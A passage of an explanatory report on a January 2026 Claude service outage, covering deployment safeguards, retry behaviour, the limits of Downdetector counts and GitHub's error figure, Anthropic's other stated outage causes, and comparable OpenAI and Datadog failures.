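The standard precaution, often called a canary release, is to try a change on a few servers first. If a bad version disables two of the example pool's 100 servers, the pool loses 20 of its 150 requests a second of spare capacity, and no user sees an error. But because the overall error rate doesn't change, engineers have to compare those two servers with the rest to detect the fault. Some faults appear only under full load or after several hours, and waiting for them delays every release. A thorough trial also has to cover all three of Claude's chip types. Ranganathan and colleagues report that at Microsoft, checks on an early "inner ring" and stricter validation of settings led to fewer server errors during deployments.

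Limiting how many servers can restart at once preserves the headroom, which is 15 servers in the example pool. But the limit also applies to urgent fixes, so a rollback may take as long as the original deployment. Engineers can lift the limit in an emergency, but they then risk taking down servers that still work.

Automatic rollback software watches the error rate after a deployment and restores the old version if errors rise, which saves the time people would spend finding the cause. It sometimes undoes a good change because of an unrelated problem, and it can't help much once an overload sustains itself. In April 2011, a network change set off an Amazon outage that lasted almost 67 hours. Engineers rolled the change back but also had to drop requests and add capacity, according to Huang and colleagues.

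Spare capacity helps against nearly every cause, and the amount needed is easy to calculate. The example pool would need 110 servers instead of 100 to lose 25 without errors, and most of the extra chips would sit idle on a normal day. Ranganathan and colleagues describe spare GPUs as the limiting factor when Microsoft moves work away from broken machines. Anthropic probably had little spare capacity, because it ran short of servers for Sonnet 4.5 a week later.

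When capacity runs out anyway, a provider can reject excess requests before its servers spend time on them. Zhang and Wang found that a small limit on the server's queue restored service after their surge. With such a limit, users who would have received a late answer get an error instead. Capping retries at 10% of first attempts also restored service, but many requests from the surge never got an answer. Another method attached each retry to the work already under way for the same request. Every request then got an answer, some of them late, but the server had to keep working for clients that had left. When the server dropped such work immediately, the method no longer restored service.

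The last safeguard is in the customers' software. Retries at fixed intervals tend to arrive in waves. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in software that uses several AI providers, describes many agents all retrying one second after an error and overwhelming the provider again each time. Waiting longer after each failure, with some randomness, spreads the retries out. This is called exponential backoff with jitter. AWS's *Retries*, a guide for users of Amazon's cloud, also describes a quota that stops a program from retrying when its attempts keep failing. The drawback is a longer wait after a brief fault, when an immediate retry would have worked.

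The spacing of retries can determine whether an overloaded server recovers, at least in a model. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30. When clients retried every four steps, a large enough surge left the server permanently overloaded. Exponential backoff, which makes clients wait longer after each failed attempt, removed the failure. Serving new requests before retries could do the same without the extra delay, but limiting the number of retries did not rule the failure out.

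Anthropic's libraries already use exponential backoff, and the current versions also follow a "retry-after" header, which Anthropic can use to tell a customer's program how long to wait. Developers can undo much of the benefit by adding their own retries. If a program makes up to three attempts and each goes through a library that also makes up to three, one question can reach Claude nine times.

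## What the 1,500 reports and other figures measure

The website Downdetector received more than 1,500 reports about the outage, and GitHub recorded a 4.5% error rate in Copilot. These two public figures can't be combined to estimate how severe the outage was for Claude as a whole, because the first is a count of complaints and the second is the share of requests that failed at a single customer.

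### How Downdetector counts

Downdetector collects reports on its national websites from people who say a service isn't working for them, and adds signs of trouble from social media and elsewhere on the web. It tracks over 14,000 services, according to GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators. It confirms an incident when reports rise well above the service's usual level.

Downdetector needs this baseline because people report problems every day, sometimes because of faults in their own phones or connections. Two hundred reports might be normal for a huge service but signal a serious problem at a small one. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* describes a study of AI outages in which Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, set the threshold at ten times the usual daily count. The Inshorts summary of January 14 gave no baseline for Claude, so readers couldn't tell how unusual 1,500 reports were.

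*Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures* (Cetin, 2021), a bachelor's thesis, analyzed Downdetector's data on three large cloud companies for 2018–2020. At the time, Downdetector counted reports in 15-minute slots, and each failure page covered just under 24 hours. Cetin warns that one person can report twice, and that reports may taper off while a service is still broken because everyone who wanted to complain already has. The second problem matters here because the outage lasted hours.

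### A total or a peak

The figure of 1,500 reports comes from a NewsBytes article published at 12:09 UTC, more than two hours before Anthropic's incident ended. Mishra repeated the figure for Inshorts but wrote "users" instead of "reports", and the two counts may differ if one person can report twice. The number appears to have no independent source.

It's also unclear whether 1,500 was a total or the highest count in one 15-minute slot. About fourteen slots passed between Anthropic's first post and the article. If 1,500 was the total for that time, Downdetector received an average of just over 100 reports per slot. If it was the peak, the total could have been as high as 21,000. A total for the previous 24 hours would go back to midday on January 13, so it might include complaints about an earlier failure.

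Press coverage of a later outage affecting Opus 4.6 had the same problem. People Matters, a business news site, reported 1,952 complaints from US users within 24 hours, then cited another snapshot that suggested a much higher number at the peak. A peak can't exceed the total that contains it, so the two numbers must have covered different places or times.

It also matters which country the reports came from. During an outage on August 24, 2026, Downdetector received over 1,300 reports from the US and over 180 from India, according to the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. NewsBytes is also Indian, but that doesn't show which country its figure covered. If it covered only India, the count was about eight times India's count in August. If it covered the US, the number is striking because it was so early there. When NewsBytes published, it was 07:09 in New York and 04:09 in San Francisco.

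Users don't report an outage while they are asleep. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) describes a major GitHub failure on July 13, 2020. GitHub began investigating at 04:06 UTC, but no users reported the failure at first, because it was early morning in Europe and late evening in the US. Reports increased as the morning went on. On January 14, many Americans slept through the first hours of the outage, so the US count could have risen simply because people woke up.

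### From reports to affected users

Estimating the number of affected users from reports requires knowing what share of those users report the problem. 1,500 reports would mean 150,000 affected users if one in 100 reported it, or 1.5 million if one in 1,000 did. The real share is unknown and probably varies a lot from one outage to the next.

Two outages in July 2026 suggest how much the number of reports can vary. A Claude outage of under an hour drew over 2,000, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage*, an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) gives just over 250 for a ChatGPT outage that reached users in the US, Europe, India and Japan, though ChatGPT almost certainly had more users. The ChatGPT outage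 may have been milder, or the two counts may not cover the same places and periods.

An error rate is even harder to estimate, because it also requires the number of requests. One person might file a report after a single failed question, and another after an agent has failed 500 times.

These counts mostly exclude failures in software that runs unattended, because a program that receives a 529 error doesn't file a report on Downdetector. If a company's overnight job fails, an engineer might file one report in the morning, or none. Users of a downstream service may not know that it depends on Claude, so they complain about that service instead. Something similar probably happens with cloud companies. Cetin counted 118,415 reports over 452 failures of Amazon's cloud, an average of about 260 per failure, even though many popular apps and websites run on it.

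The reports mainly miss failures in work that nobody is watching, but they do include developers. In the August outage, 55% of the Indian reports concerned Claude Code, according to the Free Press Journal.

User reports on sites like Downdetector are better for detecting large failures than for measuring them. Talluri and colleagues compared companies' status pages with Outage.Report, a similar website. User reports coincided with four of GitHub's five major incidents and two of Amazon's four, but many minor incidents had no matching reports. Anthropic confirmed the January 14 outage, so the 1,500 reports show only that a fair number of people noticed it.

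Automated tests don't depend on users choosing to report a problem. ThousandEyes, which sells such tests and competes with Downdetector, runs billions of measurements a day and criticizes crowdsourced reports as potentially inaccurate. But a test of whether claude.ai loads could easily have passed on January 14 while some requests to Opus failed. Measuring this outage would have required sending real questions to both models and counting the replies.

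### The one published error rate

GitHub had something close to that, because Copilot constantly sends real requests to Opus 4.5. It reported that users encountered a 4.5% error rate with the model between about 10:20 and 11:25 UTC.

This was a small problem compared with Copilot's outage a day earlier, when a configuration error at GitHub caused an average of 18% of Copilot requests to fail, with a peak of 100%, according to GitHub (2026). GitHub's availability report for January covers that outage and another on January 15, but not the trouble with Claude. IsDown rated Anthropic's incident "major" and GitHub's "minor".

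The 4.5% is an average for one customer. The rate on Anthropic's own servers may have been quite different, partly because Copilot may not have sent all its Opus requests to Anthropic. By April 2026, GitHub's documentation listed Amazon, Anthropic and Google as hosts of Copilot's Claude models, including both models in the outage. If a third of Copilot's Opus requests went to Anthropic and produced all the errors, Anthropic's error rate for those requests was 13.5%.

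Retries could hide even more failures. If Copilot retried each failed request once before showing an error, and every attempt had the same independent chance of failing, then a 4.5% failure rate for requests would mean that about 21% of attempts failed, because 0.21² is roughly 0.045. With two retries, the figure would be about 36%. GitHub hasn't said whether it counted attempts or final results.

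Both effects would make 4.5% an underestimate of how often Anthropic's servers failed during that hour. But the figure could be too high for other customers if Copilot's requests happened to reach a badly affected group of servers. It also doesn't cover the first hour of the outage.

### Why GitHub's outage was shorter

GitHub's 65 minutes are about a quarter of Anthropic's "approximately 4 hours". The simplest explanation is that Copilot may have had a few extra errors before 10:20 and after 11:25, but too few for GitHub to count as an incident.

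Alternatively, GitHub may have sent requests to a different host when one began to fail. Having several providers allows this, but GitHub credited the recovery to "a mitigation put in place by our provider", which makes it less likely that GitHub itself switched hosts.

It also doesn't fit well with Anthropic's log. At 11:22, three minutes before Copilot's errors ended, Anthropic posted that it was still working on a fix, and it didn't announce one until 13:31. Anthropic may have been restoring capacity gradually, so that Copilot recovered before other customers did, or the provider may not have been Anthropic.

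GitHub never named the provider at fault, but its final message blamed a single provider, so it had presumably traced the errors to one company by then. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, because Copilot's errors began four minutes after Anthropic moved its own entry back to "identified". Amazon or Google is unlikely to have had a separate fault in the same model within the same hour.

Having several hosts could also explain why Copilot had no trouble with Sonnet 4.5. An earlier version of GitHub's documentation shows that in August 2025, Anthropic alone hosted Opus 4.1, while all three companies hosted Sonnet 3.7. An undated edit to the same page shows that Sonnet 4.5 already had three hosts while Opus 4.1 still had one. If Opus 4.5 also started with one host, Copilot would have had fewer alternatives for it in January. But the edit doesn't mention Opus 4.5, and GitHub's plural "providers"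 suggests that the model had at least two hosts by the day of the outage. It's just as possible that Anthropic's first fix had already restored Sonnet.

This bears on whether the outage reached customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. If Copilot was getting Sonnet 4.5 from all three companies, its clean record suggests that Sonnet was working on at least one of those clouds between 10:20 and 11:25. There is even less evidence about Opus.

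The other downstream companies published less than GitHub. Pingoru lists Intric's incident as minor, with no messages to customers.

| Company | Status entry open (UTC) | Length | Published period of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 08:34–14:17 | 5 h 43 min | "approximately 4 hours" |
| GitHub | 10:56–12:23 | 1 h 27 min | 10:20–11:25 |
| Intric | 10:55–14:27 | 3 h 32 min | None |
| BlueFlame AI | 12:06–13:34 | 1 h 28 min | None |

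GitHub's row shows that an entry can open and close well after the errors it describes. The entry opened 36 minutes after the errors began and closed 58 minutes after they ended. At 11:45, GitHub was still telling customers it was working to restore performance, although by its later account the errors had stopped 20 minutes earlier. Intric's three and a half hours could therefore include a long period when Claude was working normally.

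### What a 4.5% error rate does to an agent

An agent may need dozens of successful requests in a row. If each has a 95.5% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that 20 all succeed is:

0.955²⁰ ≈ 0.40

So about 60% of such agents would hit at least one error. Retries change this dramatically, as long as each new attempt also has an independent 4.5% chance of failing:

| Requests in the job | No retries | One retry | Two retries |
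|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| 20 | 40% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 1% | 82% | 99.1% |

If failures were independent, an error rate of 4.5% would hardly matter with Anthropic's default of two retries, but failures in an outage tend to cluster. A retry sent a second later may reach the same overloaded servers. Because Anthropic pins sessions to particular servers, some agents could also fail repeatedly while others are unaffected.

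In the most clustered case, 4.5% of agents fail on every request and the rest never fail. Then 95.5% of the 20-request jobs finish without any retries, and retrying doesn't help the others. Compared with evenly spread failures, clustering therefore lets more jobs finish when agents don't retry, but fewer when they do. GitHub's single percentage doesn't show how clustered the failures were.

If GitHub measured the 4.5% after its own retries, the "no retries" column applies, because the figure already accounts for them. Even then, an agent that saves its progress can wait after an error and continue from the last completed step, while one that starts over may lose hours of work.

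### Whether an outage is an "AI incident"

People mostly associate AI incident databases with AI systems that behave badly, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. On January 14, as far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, the models behaved normally whenever servers were available to run them. Whether an outage like this belongs in these databases depends on what counts as harm.

The OECD's monitor includes outages. Its entry on the July 2026 Claude outage classifies the event as an AI incident, though a "limited" one, and lists the harm as economic or property damage. The longer outage of January 14 would qualify by the same standard.

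That entry is weakly reasoned, however. It says that disrupting critical infrastructure would qualify as an incident, but that Claude isn't critical infrastructure and nobody reported injuries, rights violations or other significant harm. It still classes the outage as an incident, because losing the service is itself a harm. By that standard, almost any outage that users notice would count, whether or not it disrupted critical infrastructure.

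Other entries apply the idea differently. The one on the July ChatGPT outage, which drew about 250 complaints, refers to disruption of "critical digital workflows". OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), about failures that September, calls the disruption "a direct harm to users' ability to access and use the AI services". OECD's *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026), about an outage in June, acknowledges that nobody had reported direct physical harm or a legal violation.

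Some of this inconsistency may come from how the OECD produces the entries. It marks the explanation of the July Claude outage as AI-generated, and the page carries a notice that the information should not be treated as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. The label "AI incident" thus comes from a language model applying the OECD's definitions, and is a weak basis for judging how serious an outage was. A stronger case for serious harm would need evidence of what people lost when Claude failed, such as a missed deadline or a hospital system that stopped working, and no such evidence is publicly known for January 14.

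## Other Claude failures and their stated causes

Between December 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic published causes for at least five other Claude outages. Users mostly saw errors or long waits each time, but the faults were in different parts of the system and needed different repairs. The details in the table come from Anthropic's status page.

| Date | What failed | Length | Stated cause | Repair | Promised prevention |
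|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 14, 2025 | Opus 4.5 and the Sonnet models | 78 minutes | A routing mistake dropped traffic on its way to the servers | Reversed the mistake | A review of detection and prevention |
| January 12–13, 2026 | Opus 4.5 | About 2 hours over two incidents | Mismatched settings sent too much traffic to some servers | Corrected the settings | Safeguards against mismatches, already added |
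| January 21 | Sonnet 4.5 | 86 minutes | Too little capacity allocated | Added capacity | Monitoring to detect shortages earlier |
| March 11 | Claude.ai, and sign-ins to Claude Code and the developer console | 2 h 54 min | A database slowed down after routine maintenance | Not described | None |
| March 26–27 | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 9 h 31 min from first post to normal service | A network slowdown between parts of the serving system | Moved the work to healthy infrastructure | None |

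Of the other failures, December's is the most like the one on January 14, when a deployment reduced serving capacity. An Anthropic engineer blamed the December failure on an "overlapping route advertisement". Routers keep a list of where to send traffic for each range of addresses, and if two entries cover the same address, they use the more specific one. A mistaken entry can therefore draw traffic away from working servers. The effect on users is the same as if those servers were switched off, and the repair is to undo a change, as in a rollback.

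The fix on January 14 took hours, though, whereas in December nearly all of the time was spent finding the fault. The servers had been running throughout the December failure with their models in memory, and service recovered within minutes of the fault being found.

### Working servers, badly shared traffic

Anthropic said the January 12–13 problems occurred because inference servers had mismatched configurations, which made the load balancer spread traffic unevenly and overload some of them. It didn't report losing any servers.

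The invented pool from earlier shows how this causes errors even when the pool has spare capacity. Its 100 servers can each handle 10 requests a second, and users send 850 a second in total. Suppose a wrong setting makes the load balancer send 20 of the servers twice as many requests as the others. Those 20 each receive about 14.2 requests a second but can answer only 10, while the other 80 each receive about 7.1. Roughly 83 of the 850 requests fail every second, or 9.8%.

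That is close to the 11.8% that fail when the same pool loses 25 servers, so an engineer couldn't tell from the error rate alone which of the two had happened. Adding servers is a poor remedy for uneven traffic, since this pool would need 50 more before the overloaded 20 could keep up. Correcting the setting fixes the problem without any new servers.

It's unclear how Anthropic counted its "approximately 2 hours". The entry for January 13 was open for 22 minutes, and an entry for Opus 4.5 was open for 53 minutes the evening before, for a total of only an hour and a quarter. But Anthropic's *Elevated rate of errors for multiple models* (2026) covers trouble that began earlier that evening, at 18:10 UTC. Staff moved that entry to "monitoring" at 18:39, opened the Opus entry at 19:21, and closed both at 20:14. Adding the 29 minutes from 18:10 to 18:39 brings the total to 1 hour and 44 minutes,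 which is closer. If Anthropic counted this way, the mismatch may have affected more than Opus 4.5, the only model Anthropic named in its explanation.

### Whether January 12–13 led to January 14

Anthropic published its explanation of the January 12–13 failures less than 14 hours before it opened the entry for January 14. No source reports that the faulty deployment carried the new safeguards or a follow-up to the corrected settings. Anthropic doesn't mention the earlier failures in its explanation of January 14, and it changes its systems so often that two faults in three days could have separate causes.

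The safeguards it promised also address different mistakes. A check that all servers have matching settings would pass a bad deployment that changed every server in the same way. It could also interfere with a canary release, which deliberately makes a few servers differ from the rest for a while.

A half-finished deployment can leave servers mismatched, so the January 12–13 failures may also have begun with a deployment. Anthropic hasn't said how the mismatch arose.

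### Too little capacity, and faults that resemble it

The January 21 failure happened because demand for Sonnet 4.5 exceeded the capacity Anthropic had set aside for it, so there was no faulty change to undo. Errors began at about 14:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. in New York and mid-afternoon in much of Europe.

Anthropic posted its first message 44 minutes later, more than halfway through the incident. Users had slower responses as well as errors, which may partly explain the delay. When a pool gradually runs short of capacity, requests can wait in a queue before any fail, and an alarm based only on the error rate doesn't go off during that time. Anthropic's promise of monitoring that detects capacity constraints earlier is consistent with this explanation.

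Service recovered within 25 minutes once Anthropic identified the shortage. That is too little time to buy or install chips, so the company must have had some it could assign to Sonnet, perhaps by taking them from other work. Restoring capacity took far longer on January 14, which suggests that finding machines was not the only difficulty that day.

An apparent shortage can have another cause. In the London talk, Palcuie described an incident that "happens quite often with Claude", in which servers lose their KV cache. They then have to reprocess many prompts, and no computing power has been set aside for that. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when errors appear, and both fall together.

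Claude misreads these graphs every time, according to Palcuie, who had corrected it six or seven times. It concludes that traffic has risen and recommends more servers, when the engineers should be finding out why the cache disappeared. This explanation easily persuades new team members. There is no sign that Anthropic made the same mistake about January 21, but "insufficient capacity" can describe a failure's symptom as well as its cause.

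Palcuie also recounted a rise in 500 errors on Opus 4.5 on December 31. The requests that Claude examined each contained exactly 22 images, a number that triggered a bug in the image-processing code. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, all from a batch of roughly 4,000 created in the same period, apparently for fraud. Adding servers wouldn't have fixed the errors. Undoing a recent deployment wouldn't have either, because the faulty code had been in use for weeks.

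### A slow database

On March 11, requests on Claude.ai were slow or failed, and people couldn't sign in to Claude Code or the developer console. The models kept working, and requests through the API were unaffected. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026) attributes the problems to the company's main application database, which became very slow at reading and writing data after routine maintenance.

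The March 11 failure depended on which product a customer used. Someone using the chat website couldn't have avoided the errors by switching models, as customers in principle could on January 14. A company whose software called the API directly would have noticed nothing.

The sign-in problem also affected "refreshed" sign-ins. Programs such as Claude Code typically hold a proof of identity that expires and must be renewed, so people who were already working could have lost access one after another as theirs expired. The number of people locked out may therefore have grown even if the database got no worse.

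Like the January 14 outage, this one followed a change Anthropic itself had made. But database maintenance can be much harder to reverse than a software deployment, because the data keeps changing in the meantime. Anthropic never described the repair. At 17:19 UTC it announced that it had identified the issue, but it later said that errors had returned to their usual level at 17:11. The database may have recovered before anyone fully understood the problem, or staff may have posted the update late.

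Runtime argued that week that the real cause of the outage was infrastructure that couldn't keep up with demand. It cited a 55% jump in downloads of the Claude mobile app the week before, which followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Heavy use could well have made the maintenance riskier, since a busy database has less spare capacity. But Anthropic didn't mention demand in its explanation, and the timing is the only evidence for a connection.

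### A slow network

The March 26–27 failure lasted the longest. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) attributes it to a decline in network performance that disrupted communication between parts of the serving system. Healthy servers could still fail to respond in a case like this.

Anthropic didn't name the parts. One possibility follows from how Claude produces a reply. Palcuie said it first reads the prompt, then generates tokens from the stored results, and he mentioned servers dedicated to the first phase. If other servers handle the second, the stored results (the KV cache), which can be gigabytes in size, have to cross the network between them. A network that was slow but still working could then delay replies or cause them to fail.

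Anthropic first posted at 06:59 UTC on March 27 (23:59 on March 26 in California). Its next post came more than four hours later, a much longer gap than any on January 14, when the longest before the fix was 79 minutes. At 11:21 Anthropic added that Sonnet 4.6 was also producing more errors than usual. Sonnet had recovered by 12:00, and Opus returned to its usual error rate at 13:40. Anthropic said service was fully back to normal at 16:30.

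During the recovery, Anthropic, which rarely publishes error rates, put the rate for Opus 4.6 at about 0.4%. The company called this "still high", so the model's usual rate must have been lower. The 4.5% that GitHub reported for Opus 4.5 on January 14 was about eleven times as high, though the comparison is rough because GitHub measured what its own users experienced and the models were different.

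Palcuie posted the explanation in the Hacker News thread started by timpera, but wrote "our cloud infrastructure" where the status page has "our infrastructure". Anthropic may have wanted to avoid appearing to blame a supplier, or the word "cloud" may have dropped out in editing. Moving work to healthy infrastructure is a sensible response to a fault that engineers can't quickly repair. But it requires healthy infrastructure with spare capacity, so it might not have helped on January 14 if the deployment had reached every server.

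### The failures without a cause

These are failures that Anthropic chose to explain. It opened at least ten status entries about failing Claude models in January 2026, counting the January 10 entry for the long-text version of Sonnet. Only three, those of January 13, 14 and 21, have postmortems.

Two of the unexplained failures occurred on January 28. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) covers the first, which Anthropic first posted about at 11:30 UTC and which was over by 11:50. Errors returned at 13:41 and lasted until 14:12. In a second entry with the same title, Anthropic described this as a repeat of the earlier incident but gave no cause for either. The first fix had evidently not lasted, much as on January 14. Staff had already closed the first entry, so they opened a new one instead of returning the first to an earlier stage. One underlying fault can therefore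 appear as two incidents.

The January 7 failure of Opus 4.5 also has no published cause, and another failure that Anthropic began investigating on January 25 at 08:05 UTC has none either. Staff announced a fix within two hours, but at 04:53 the next morning they posted that they were still monitoring the results.

At least seven of the January entries name Opus 4.5. Several of them could share one persistent weakness, or demand for a popular new model could have exceeded its server capacity in a different way each time. Because most of the failures have no published cause, nobody outside Anthropic can say how common bad deployments were. The explained failures may also be unrepresentative, if Anthropic writes postmortems mainly for longer failures or for those it understands quickly.

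### Worse answers without errors

In August and September 2025, many requests that appeared to succeed returned worse answers than they should have. Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs that overlapped in time:

- **Wrong servers.** Requests with short texts went to servers meant for long ones, as the incident-software company Rootly explains. This affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ.
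- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on TPU servers caused errors while they were generating tokens. Some answers contained odd characters or broken code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on August 25–28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- **A compiler bug.** A model scores every possible next token, and the software then chooses among those with the highest scores. A hidden fault in the program that prepares code for TPUs disturbed this step, and Haiku 3.5 gave worse answers for almost two weeks.

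The 16% is the share of requests that the first bug misdirected, and some of those probably still got good answers. It therefore can't be compared with an error rate, which counts only failed requests.

Heavy load caused none of the three, which distinguishes them from the January 14 outage. Many users suspected that Anthropic was quietly saving computing power. A provider short of servers could in principle serve everyone a worse model that needs less computing power, giving users poor answers instead of errors, but Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

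The first bug lasted from August 5 to September 4, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). The company opened its first incident about quality in early September, roughly four weeks after the bug appeared. Anthropic took 44 minutes to post the January 21 shortage on its status page, and thought it should have noticed the problem sooner.

Much of the gap exists because software can detect a failed request more easily than a bad answer. A failed request returns an error code, so software can automatically count the failure, retry the request and alert an engineer. When the answer is bad, the server still returns a success code, so the load balancer treats the server as working and the customer's program goes on to use the wrong summary or buggy code.

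Small declines in the quality of Claude's answers are hard to distinguish from random variation in test results. Suppose Claude normally passes 80% of the questions in a test, and a bug halves its chance of passing on 1% of requests. The overall pass rate falls by only 0.4 percentage points. Engineers would need about 80,000 answers from before the bug and as many from after it for that drop to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. If the bug affected 16% of requests, about 350 answers from each period would be enough. Both figures assume that test questions reach the faulty servers as often as users' requests do, which can easily be false if the bug affects only one type of chip.

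Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as admitting that its tests missed the decline partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the bad answers. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to any single cause.

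Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, run in more places, and better tools for investigating complaints. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, thought this missed a more basic problem, an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. He also pointed out that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its results. A unit test could catch a specific fault in choosing tokens without evaluating whole answers.

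Quality fell again the following spring, this time because of changes to Claude's products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, made between March 4 and April 16, 2026, none of which affected the API. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. It introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It also added an instruction to write less, which contributed to worse code.

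The bug in idle sessions also made Claude reread text that would otherwise have been in the cache, which Anthropic believes used up customers' allowances faster. The bug reached users on March 26, the day the network trouble began, and affected the same two models. The two problems are probably unrelated, because moving work to other infrastructure ended the network errors on March 27, but Anthropic didn't fix the bug until April 10.

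That bug had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. When the company later gave Opus 4.7 the faulty change to review, along with the related code, it found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for changes that might make Claude less capable. Those precautions would also help against a bad deployment, but only if the tests measure the right thing. Several weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm from the instruction to write less, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop.

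## Comparable failures at OpenAI and Microsoft

Anthropic's three-sentence explanation of the January 14 outage leaves out what the deployment changed, how many requests failed and why the repair took hours. OpenAI has published such details about several outages that its own changes caused. Two studies of Microsoft's AI services break down many serious failures by cause, which helps in judging how unusual a bad deployment is.

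### Servers without a network

OpenAI's outage of June 10, 2025 is the closest match, because a routine change again removed serving capacity. OpenAI traced the outage to a daily operating system update on its GPU servers. The update restarted systemd-networkd, which manages a machine's network connections, and the restart conflicted with other networking software on the servers. The servers lost their routes, the entries that specify where to send traffic, and with them their network connections.

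| Pacific time | UTC | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23:36 (June 9) | 06:36 | Servers began to lose their connections, and alerts went off |
| 01:45 | 08:45 | About 5% of requests were failing while engineers rebalanced capacity |
| 02:00 | 09:00 | Engineers began rebuilding servers, and the worst period began |
| 06:49 | 13:49 | Engineers deployed software to restart the remaining servers |
| 08:00 | 15:00 | The worst period ended |
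| 09:40 | 16:40 | All major models in the API worked again |
| 12:30 | 19:30 | The API had fully recovered |
| 15:00 | 22:00 | All services had recovered |

Error rates peaked at about 35% in ChatGPT and 25% in the API. Full recovery took 15 hours and 24 minutes.

OpenAI didn't explain why errors rose from 5% to 35% hours after the update. Growing demand could account for it, since the worst period covers the American morning. If 5% of requests fail for lack of capacity, the servers can handle 95% of demand, and if 35% fail, they can handle 65%. With the same number of working servers throughout, demand would have had to grow by a factor of:

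0.95 / 0.65 ≈ 1.46

A 46% rise between night and morning in the US is easy to believe, and retries may have contributed too. Either way, the 5% figure was a poor guide to the rest of the outage. The 4.5% that GitHub measured for Opus 4.5 on January 14 also came from an hour when most Americans were asleep, so it is weak evidence about the two hours that followed.

Engineers rebuilt the servers by re-imaging them, which means overwriting a machine's disk with a clean copy of its software. Restoring the missing routes directly would have been quicker, but engineers normally send commands to a server over the network, and these servers had no working connection. OpenAI said the recovery took longer because it lacked "break-glass" tools, which are emergency ways into a system. Hicks's *ITOps Lessons From Outages at Google Cloud and OpenAI* describes them as a way to bypass the usual deployment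 process and work directly on the machines. Using them carries some risk because it also bypasses the checks in that process.

The monitoring company Datadog had a very similar failure two years earlier. *2023-03-08 incident* (Bernaille, 2023) traced it to a security update that restarted systemd-networkd. When the program started, it deleted routing rules it didn't recognize, including ones that Datadog's networking software needed. More than 60% of the company's machines lost their connections between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC, the hour in which the operating system Ubuntu installs automatic updates by default. OpenAI's outage began at 06:36 UTC, which suggests that its machines were updating on the same schedule, though OpenAI hasn't named its operating system.

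Datadog normally rolled out changes in stages and waited between a week and a month after each one. The automatic update bypassed this process and reached machines at three cloud companies within an hour. A company that stages its own deployments carefully can still change most of its servers at once if they install updates automatically.

Datadog's recovery differed by cloud provider. On Google's and Microsoft's clouds, the machines kept running without a network, and restarting them was enough. On Amazon's cloud, automatic checks had replaced about 60% of the machines in one region by 08:00 UTC. Replacing them quickly restored services such as web pages but destroyed data on their local disks. Replacing an inference server does less harm, since the new server can load another copy of the model.

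By the time OpenAI published its explanation, it had turned off automatic daily updates on GPU servers and changed their settings to prevent the conflict. It was still working on three other measures:

- An audit of settings on all its servers, to find similar risks.
- Faster recovery, especially for GPU servers and clusters.
- Regular drills for disasters.

Outsiders can check at least some of this against later outages, unlike Anthropic's promise of unspecified "safeguards". But OpenAI also left out the number of disconnected servers, calling it only "significant", so outsiders can't work out how much spare capacity it had.

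Hicks argued that the circumstances of the outage were already evidence against a surge in traffic. It began late on a Monday night in California, and problems caused by load often end within hours, once traffic falls or the company adds servers. The same reasoning would have led to the right conclusion about the January 14 outage, but it is only a rule of thumb, because an overload can outlast the surge that started it.

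The June outage is also one of the few for which Downdetector reports can be compared with a known error rate. Users filed nearly 2,000 reports at the peak, according to The Express Tribune's *ChatGPT resumes operations after significant global outage* (2025). That isn't much more than the 1,500 for Claude on January 14, although about a third of ChatGPT's requests were failing at the worst point.

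### A test on too small a scale

On December 11, 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or worked badly for more than four hours. The cause was a new monitoring service that OpenAI had introduced to make its systems more reliable.

OpenAI manages its servers with Kubernetes, software that runs large groups of machines called clusters. Kubernetes has a control plane, which manages the machines, and a data plane, where the machines do work such as running models. The monitoring service was supposed to collect detailed information about the control plane. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), engineers tried it on a test cluster on December 10 and found no problems.

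The service made every machine in a cluster send demanding requests to the control plane, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. If the work per request is proportional to the number of machines, n, then the total load grows with the square of n:

total load ∝ n requests × n work per request = n²

A cluster 50 times as large as the test cluster would then put 2,500 times as much load on its control plane. OpenAI didn't publish the sizes, but it confirmed that the fault appeared only in clusters above a certain size. Before the rollout, engineers had checked how much memory and processing power the service would use, but not how much load it would put on the control plane.

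Models that are already running don't normally need continuous access to the control plane. But OpenAI's services found one another through DNS, which translates names into network addresses, and its DNS depended on the control plane. Each machine cached the addresses it had recently looked up, so after the control plane failed, services could still reach one another until those addresses expired, over about 20 minutes.

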